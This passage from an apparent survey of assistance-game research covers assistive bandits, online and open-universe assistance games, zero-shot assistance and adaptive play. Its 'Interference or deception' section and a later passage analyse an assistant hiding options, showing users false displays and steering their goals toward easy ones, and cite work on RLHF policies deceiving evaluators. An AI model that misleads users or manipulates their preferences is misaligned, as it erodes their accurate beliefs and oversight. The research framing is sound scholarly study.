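R should therefore show her the summary. She picks the wrong flag 27% of the time when she reads in the manual that the difference is only 1, but 1.8% of the time with the summary.

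Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that the manual is longer and easier to misread, but the formula doesn't represent this. In the model, H makes more mistakes because she sometimes learns from the manual that the choice hardly matters. If long documents do cause more errors, that would be another reason to show the summary, and the modeller would have to add it separately.

The result also depends on how noisy H is.

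| β | Manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The manual is better below about β = 0.77. A very noisy person responds only weakly to differences in value, so it helps her to see when the difference is 7. Emmons and colleagues prove that in any single decision, extra information does no harm if β is small enough. If the information affects only how much better the best option is, and never which option is best, withholding it is better once β is large enough. (The printed inequality for this second result is reversed, but the proof gives the direction stated here.) As β grows further, the advantage of withholding shrinks towards zero, as the last row suggests, because H makes almost no mistakes either way.

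For any β, multiplying all the rewards by a suitable number gives a game in which R should interfere at both levels. Communication doesn't help, since neither player has anything to tell the other. In the model, the incentive disappears completely only if H avoids these mistakes and plays a best response. For real systems, Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when interference occurs and letting them override it.

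Guo and Spiess found a similar effect with a different model of human error. They used data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area to simulate a naive reader who estimates a house's characteristics. Showing her up to ten features of each house, chosen by an algorithm, led to smaller losses than showing her all 43 features other than the price. This reader makes no random mistakes, but she may draw the wrong conclusion from a feature that is unusual for that particular house, and the algorithm can leave such features out.

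### The rule that information cannot hurt

In decision theory, more information never makes a single optimal decision-maker worse off, because she can ignore it. This isn't true of games in general. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give an example with two competing manufacturers. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output, and production is free. If they choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second manufacturer sees the first one's output before choosing, the first makes 6 and the second makes 3. The extra information leaves the second worse off, because it now earns 9 instead of 16.

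That loss comes from the conflict between the two players. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) contrasts zero-sum games with team problems. If everything else stays the same, more information can't lower a team's best joint payoff, just as extra messages couldn't lower it in the off-switch game. Assistance games are team problems, so the three incentives for interference need another explanation.

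R uses its knowledge of which versions are compatible to decide which to hide, so the filtered list contains information that the full list doesn't. The rule compares a signal only with a garbling that doesn't depend on the state, so it doesn't determine which list is better. The rule does hold when we compare whole policies, and Emmons and colleagues describe their policy-level theorem as its extension to cooperation between several players. Earlier extensions to games with common interests covered only players who act once and simultaneously, so no player could affect what another saw.

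The other two incentives arise because H doesn't play a best response, a case the rule doesn't cover. The naive user of the cluster ignores how useful her choice is to R as evidence, and the noisy user of the manual doesn't always pick the option she knows to be better.

### Hiding products from a shopper

Emmons and colleagues simulated a simple shopping game to see how the first and third incentives combine. Each of five products has two attributes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. H can see the first attribute of every product, and R can see the second attribute of some of them. R hides a fixed number of products, and H picks one of the rest with probability proportional to exp(βx), where x is the product's first attribute.

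R can't see H's attribute, so its best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second attribute, counting an attribute it can't see as 0.5. Hiding a product signals to H that it is probably a poor choice, but it may also remove one that is excellent on the attribute she can see.

The researchers varied β from 0.01 to 100 with R seeing two attributes. They also varied the number of attributes R sees from none to five, with an H who always picks the highest attribute she can see (β = ∞). They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. The game is simple enough to calculate the expected values exactly, and they show the same pattern as the simulation.

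| | None hidden | 1 hidden | 2 hidden | 3 hidden | 4 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = ∞, R sees none | **1.33** | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| β = ∞, R sees two | 1.33 | **1.35** | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| β = ∞, R sees all five | 1.33 | 1.38 | **1.42** | **1.42** | 1.33 |
| β near 0, R sees two | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | **1.21** |

If R has no private information, hiding anything makes the result worse. The more R knows, the more it should hide, up to a point. When H chooses almost at random, R should hide four products and so make the choice for her, even though it sees only two attributes and she sees five.

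Hiding products is still less effective than telling H about them. If R saw all five attributes and could tell H what they were, she could pick the product with the highest total, which would be worth about 1.48 on average. The best R can do by hiding a fixed number of products is 1.42. R would do at least as well if it decided how many to hide after seeing the attributes, so the table may understate the benefit of hiding. But this H never responds to R's hiding products, and a real shopper might look for the missing ones.

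### Interference or deception

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because H can keep calibrated beliefs if she knows R's policy. Interference then leaves her more uncertain but doesn't mislead her. For example, if she knows R removes incompatible versions, she won't conclude that a missing version is unavailable.

The reason is weaker for the naive humans in the paper's examples. Someone who trusts the filtered list will wrongly believe that the missing versions are unavailable, though this does her no harm. In the cluster example, the user may intentionally choose a GPU node but get a CPU node. She benefits on average, because R makes a better choice for her later, but many people would still call this deception if nobody had told her that the display might be false.

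*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF when the people who give feedback see only part of what the AI does. It proves conditions under which the resulting policies inflate their apparent performance, and it calls this behavior deceptive. The incentive is different in an assistance game, such as the CUDA installation example, where R gets no reward merely for creating a false impression.

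## Relaxing the other assumptions: changing, unknown and open-ended preferences

In a CIRL game, H knows exactly what she wants, her preferences never change, and R knows in advance everything she might want. Researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time. Similarly, partially observable games drop the assumption that both players see the whole world, and multi-principal games drop the assumption that there is only one human.

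| Usual assumption | Model that drops it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| H knows θ | Assistive bandit | H has to learn θ from the rewards she receives |
| θ stays the same | Online assistance game | θ can change every round |
| R can list the possible values of θ | Open-universe assistance game | A changing set of goals replaces θ |
| R knows how H makes decisions | Zero-shot assistance | H's biases become a second hidden parameter |
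| R knows the reward function apart from θ | Action-only helping | R has no model of the reward at all |

### When the human is still learning what she likes

People often can't tell whether they will like a food or a way of arranging their desk until they have tried it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. It has N options, called arms, and each arm pays random rewards with an average that the player doesn't know. Here θ consists of the parameters of these reward distributions. Each round has three steps:

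1. H suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and what they paid.
2. R pulls that arm or another one, based on H's suggestions and its own past pulls.
3. H sees which arm R pulled and what it paid.

R never sees the rewards. H's policy takes her past rewards as an input, in place of the θ it would take in a CIRL game. Regret is the total shortfall compared with always pulling the best arm.

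If H knew which arm was best and made only occasional, independent mistakes, R could pull the arm she had suggested most often. The expected regret would then stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasted. No assistant can achieve this if H is learning, because even a single player who sees every reward has regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

Following the most frequent suggestion can also fail badly when H is still learning. Suppose a familiar café is always worth 0.5 to H, and a new one is worth 1 on 80% of visits and 0 on the rest. H always suggests the café with the best average so far, and she tries the new one first. With probability 0.2, that first visit is worth 0, and she suggests the familiar café from then on. If R follows her suggestions, she never learns more about the new café, and the pair loses 0.3 per round on average, forever.

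R can prevent this by exploring on her behalf. It sends her to each café from time to time, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise follows her most frequent suggestion. Chan and colleagues proved that the average regret per round then tends to zero, provided that H suggests the arm with the best average to date more often than any other arm. She eventually has accurate estimates for every arm, and the share of rounds spent exploring shrinks towards zero.

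### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

Someone who learns well alone is not always the easiest person to assist. "Win-stay, lose-shift" is a simple strategy for rewards of 0 or 1, in which H suggests the last arm again if it paid 1 and otherwise a different one at random. With two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, someone who plays this way alone pulls the better arm 75% of the time, so she earns an average of 0.1 less per round than if she always pulled it, however long she plays.

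The same strategy is ideal when H has an assistant. R can infer that the last arm gave a reward of 1 if H repeats it and 0 if she switches. R can therefore reconstruct every reward and follow the best bandit strategy. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the assisted pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner that played alone.

Chan and colleagues also proved that R can keep its probability of choosing a wrong arm to at most f only if H's suggestions carry at least (1 − f) log₂N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. With 16 arms and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits. In the simulations, learners whose first five suggestions carried more information about the best arm had lower regret with an assistant (a correlation of −0.82).

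H could also use her suggestions as a code, naming the first arm after a reward of 0 and the second after a reward of 1, regardless of which arm she wants next. Hadfield-Menell points out that such codes can be optimal but do arbitrarily badly if R decodes them differently. In the example with two arms, an assistant that read the code backwards would conclude that the arms give a reward of 1 on 20% and 60% of pulls, and would settle on the worse arm. This is again the problem of choosing between equilibria.

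The simulations also measured how much R's model of H matters. The table shows how much an assistant changed the total reward over 50 rounds.

| How H learns | R has the correct model | R assumes she already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the best arm so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (suggests each arm with the probability that it is best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
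| Upper credible limit (favors promising and little-known arms) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

R could have avoided the loss of 0.71 in the last row by copying H's suggestions, so the loss comes from imperfect training. An assistant trained for the first kind of learner also helped the next three, so R doesn't always need exactly the right model of H. But an assistant trained for the Gittins learner made things worse for every type of human except one.

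For a fixed human policy, R's problem is still a POMDP, but it is harder than in the base case because the hidden state includes what H has experienced as well as θ. R therefore needs a belief about H's beliefs. Chan and colleagues avoided computing this belief explicitly by training a neural network with memory.

### When preferences change every round

In the online assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, θ can change every round. What R learns about θ in one round may be useless in the next, but R can still learn what H's actions mean. In round t, H sees θ_t and acts, R sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. A human policy assigns an action to each θ, and an assistant policy assigns a response to each human action.

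The measure of success is assistance regret. Over T rounds, it is

α · max Σ r(π^H, π^R; θ_t) − Σ r_t

where the maximum is over all pairs of fixed policies and r_t is the reward that H and R actually received in round t. The first sum is what the best pair would have earned if someone had chosen it with hindsight. The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets what share of that total the players have to match.

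For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, there are efficient algorithms for H and R whose assistance regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players agree on a code beforehand, this improves to T^(1/2). Over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret would be 1,000 without a code and 100 with one, an average shortfall per round of 0.1 and 0.01. Both averages tend to zero as T grows.

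H's algorithm uses the preferences so far to compute a policy for each player, and H follows hers. R doesn't know the plan, so it runs a separate learning algorithm for each of H's actions and learns from the rewards which response works best. This requires H to change her plan rarely and R to adapt quickly when she does. H can use a code to announce a new plan through a sequence of actions, so that R doesn't have to discover it by trial and error.

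### Where the 63% comes from

A small example shows why the best pair of policies is hard to find. H has one of six equally likely jobs to do, and she has two buttons. R can bring one of three toolboxes.

| Toolbox | Jobs it suits |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

R's policy assigns a toolbox to each button, and H presses a button that brings a suitable toolbox. The best policy uses A and B, which together cover all six jobs. R has nine policies to compare in this example, but with 20 buttons and 10 toolboxes it would have 10^20.

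The problem is manageable because toolboxes have diminishing returns. C covers four jobs if R has no other toolbox, adds two if R already uses A, and adds none if R uses both A and B. Functions with this property are called submodular, and efficient algorithms can find approximately optimal solutions for them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that every game of this kind has the same structure.

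Their method first lets each button hold a mixture of toolboxes, such as half A and half B. The weights of A on the two buttons then add up to 1, so the method counts job 1 as fully covered. Next, it draws a single toolbox at random for each button. If the draws are independent, both buttons get B with probability 1/4, so job 1 is covered with probability only 3/4. With n buttons and a weight of 1/n on A for each, the probability is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which falls towards 1 − 1/e as n grows.

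No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The proof relies on the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets that together cover as many elements as possible. Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover everything from collections in which no k sets cover more than slightly over 63% of the elements.

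Suppose an efficient learning algorithm guaranteed 70%. We could turn any such collection into a game with k buttons, where the sets are toolboxes and the elements are jobs, then run the algorithm on random jobs and check which toolboxes it assigns to the buttons. If those toolboxes ever cover clearly more than 63% of the jobs, some k sets must cover everything. If this doesn't happen after many rounds, there is probably no full cover. This would be a fast randomized method for solving an NP-hard problem with errors in only one direction, which would imply RP = NP.

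The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Suppose there are ten possible preferences, H has nine buttons, and the reward is 1 if R names the current preference. The best pair in hindsight assigns a button to each of the nine most frequent preferences and earns at least 90% of the maximum reward. But H and R randomize independently, and R can read each button as at most one preference with probability above one half, so R names at least one of the ten preferences correctly no more than half the time. If the next preference is always one of these, H and R earn at most 50% of the maximum, which is less than 63% of 90%.

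This is a worst case, and real people don't change their preferences to confuse an assistant. But the assistant's actions may well change their preferences, for example when a listener's taste adapts to the music it recommends, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

### When nobody can list the possible goals

Both models still need a known set Θ. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, drop this requirement for assistants based on large language models. Their example is an assistant that shops for groceries, where nobody could list every possible goal before the conversation. The user first asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12 people, and adds "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question.

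In an open-universe assistance game, a set of goals {θ_t^i} replaces θ. The number and content of the goals can change from step to step, and the transition function gives the probability of the next set. The reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies.

Under this definition, the transitions can depend on R's actions, so R can influence the user's goals. An optimal R might therefore persuade her to adopt several easy goals, since it would earn more reward from these than from one difficult goal. To prevent this, the modeller has to restrict how goals can change or use a different reward.

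Computing an exact belief over all the goals a person could express in words is intractable. Ma and colleagues approximate it with GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue). After each exchange, a language model proposes sets of goals that the user might have and removes unlikely ones. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs. The likelier set gets two win points and the other gets two loss points, with fewer points for ties. A set's score is its win points divided by its total points, so a set that wins two comparisons and loses one scores 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. The assistant acts on sets with high scores and can ask the user about the others.

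The scores replace the assistant's belief, but they aren't probabilities that add up to 1, and they aren't guaranteed to agree with Bayes' rule. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal or that it converges.

They tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was among the 20 candidates, pairwise comparison always found it, while asking the model directly succeeded 56–63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. So ranking helps only if the right goal is on the list. A prior that gives the true θ zero probability causes the same problem in a CIRL game.

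The main experiments used simulated users in grocery shopping, household robotics and coding. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. This result is fairly weak because the best version could differ between domains. The scores also came from language models, although in a small check they correlated well with human ratings for shopping carts (0.99) and robot actions (0.85).

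Tracking goals doesn't help much if the user has none to report. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that users often know too little about a subject to have complete preferences. Such users may be unable to answer a clarifying question about some feature without help, so they want assistants to elicit preferences and also help people construct them.

### When the human's biases are unknown

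In the hidden-goal MDP and similar models, R knows how H makes decisions. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022), R infers H's biases while helping her with a problem that neither has seen before. The hidden state consists of the reward parameter θ and a bias parameter κ. (De Peuter and Kaski use θ for the biases and ω for the reward.) Together, θ and κ determine H's policy, so R faces a POMDP rather than a game with two decision-makers.

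R mainly gives advice, such as "have you considered adding this museum to your trip?" In their model, H first chooses an action herself with the exp(βQ) rule, where Q is the value as she sees it. She then switches to R's suggestion with probability

exp(β₂ΔQ) / (1 + exp(β₂ΔQ))

where ΔQ is how much better the suggestion seems to her and β₂ is a second rationality parameter. If β₂ is 1 and the suggestion seems better by 1, she accepts it 73% of the time.

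Inferring both parameters changes what R should conclude when H rejects a suggestion. Suppose H likes museums with probability 1/2 and, independently, refuses to consider distant places with probability 1/2. She accepts a distant museum 80% of the time if she likes museums and has no such bias, and never accepts one otherwise. If she rejects one, the probability that she likes museums falls to 0.375. An assistant that assumed she had no bias would lower it to 0.17, and might wrongly stop suggesting museums. R can find out which explanation is right by suggesting a nearby museum.

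De Peuter and Kaski tested this with simulated users who planned day trips from 100 possible sights. About half of the users refused to add sights more than 500 meters from their current route. From the 18th interaction on, advice led to significantly better trips than leaving users to plan alone or letting R decide for them without giving advice. A hybrid that could both give advice and change the trip directly did even better, beating the same alternatives from the 8th interaction on, but users couldn't interrupt it if it made bad changes. The advisor also did better than versions that assumed all users, or none, had the bias.

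In a second task, simulated users managed a stock of three products for 50 steps.

| Who makes the decisions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| H alone | 123.7 |
| H at first, then R using the reward it inferred | 165.6 |
| R, which can hand control back to H at any step | 163.1 |
| H, with advice from R | 185.5 |
| H with advice, or R directly | 175.0 |
| R, which knows the true reward | 187.6 |

Advice did almost as well as an assistant that knew the reward. De Peuter and Kaski think this is mainly because H ignores most bad advice, whereas nobody stops R from carrying out its own bad decisions. But with advice, H has to make all 50 decisions herself. For users who wanted to make very few, letting R act on its prior without consulting them worked better.

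The simulated users followed the same model that R used to interpret them, so the results don't show how well the method works for people who don't fit that model. De Peuter and Kaski also cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that an observer can't always separate biases from preferences based on behaviour. A bias may also lead H to accept bad advice, in which case R has to know about the bias to avoid giving that advice.

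### When the assistant has no model of the reward

In a CIRL game, R knows the parameterized reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) and has a prior over θ. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) drops both assumptions. H chooses h and R chooses m, each a number or a vector, and both want to minimize a cost c(h, m) that only H knows. R looks for the lowest-cost point without estimating the cost function.

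R does this by committing to a rule for responding to H. If the last actions were h₀ and m₀, the rule has the form

m = m₀ + L(h − h₀)

which is a straight line through the last point when h and m are single numbers. H tries out actions until she finds the lowest cost on that line. R sees where she stops, chooses a line with a different slope L through the new point, and repeats the process. The old point is always on the new line, so an H who finds the best point each time never ends up worse off.

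Suppose the cost is ½h² + ½m², the players start at h = m = 1, and R alternates between slopes of 0 and 1.

| Slope | Where H stops (h, m) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1/2 |
| 1 | (−1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 |
| 0 | (0, 1/2) | 1/8 |
| 1 | (−1/4, 1/4) | 1/16 |

The cost halves each time and approaches its minimum of 0, although R is never given its formula. In a poster of the same title, Isa (2026) lists the assumptions behind the general result. The cost must be smooth and have no flat spots except at its minimum, and R's slopes must allow progress in the directions that matter. The expected gap to the minimum then shrinks by at least a constant factor in each epoch. If H's choices are noisy, the gap shrinks only to a level that depends on the noise.

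Committing to a rule can also free a pair from a trap that neither player could leave alone. In the earlier team example with cost |u₁ − u₂| + ½|u₁ + u₂ − 2|, both players were stuck at 0 because either would raise the cost by moving alone. If R commits to matching H's action, she can move both of them to 1, where the cost is 0. (The theorem doesn't cover this cost, because it has kinks.)

Isa, Ratliff and Burden tested an earlier version of the method with people in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025). In the simplest experiment, 80 participants moved a computer mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's radius was the cost, which depended on both the mouse and the algorithm. After ten iterations of two 10-second trials, the algorithm's estimates had converged on the minimum from all eight starting points. The estimates also converged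 in versions of the experiment with more dimensions, which had 20 participants each.

The researchers chose the cost themselves and showed it to the participants at every moment. They hope to use the method for exoskeletons, where the cost would be the energy a person spends walking. H would then have to feel small differences in effort, and R could learn only by letting her adapt to many settings, including poor ones. The method also relies on gradual changes in the actions, so it doesn't suit discrete choices, such as one between a sandwich and soup.

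### How useful have these models been?

Lawrence Chan, the bandit paper's first author, reviewed it in 2026 in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan considers its main result to be that an assistant which ignores the human's learning may keep her from finding out what she likes, as in the example of the two cafés. Chan now finds the win-stay, lose-shift result "pretty obvious" and thinks the whole setting may be too simple to be interesting. Chan also thinks that the paper should have included data from real people, and that it left unclear how to build a model of human learning into a practical algorithm.

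Chan is harsher about assistance games in general, judging them too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory either. By 2022, AI developers had adopted a cruder method, RLHF.

The criticism of the theory now looks too strong. For one-step games with changing preferences, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have shown that an efficient pair of algorithms can reach 63% of the optimum and that no efficient algorithm is likely to guarantee more. Work on off switches and observation interference has also produced results that cannot be stated in a model with a single decision-maker.

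Chan's practical criticism holds up better. AssistanceZero handled about 10^400 possible goals and helped real players, far beyond the 2016 examples, but it did so in a single video game and needed a human model fitted to recordings of that game. Ma and colleagues use large language models, but they replace each step of the solution with prompts, so their results are better evidence for keeping an explicit list of goals than for solving an assistance game.
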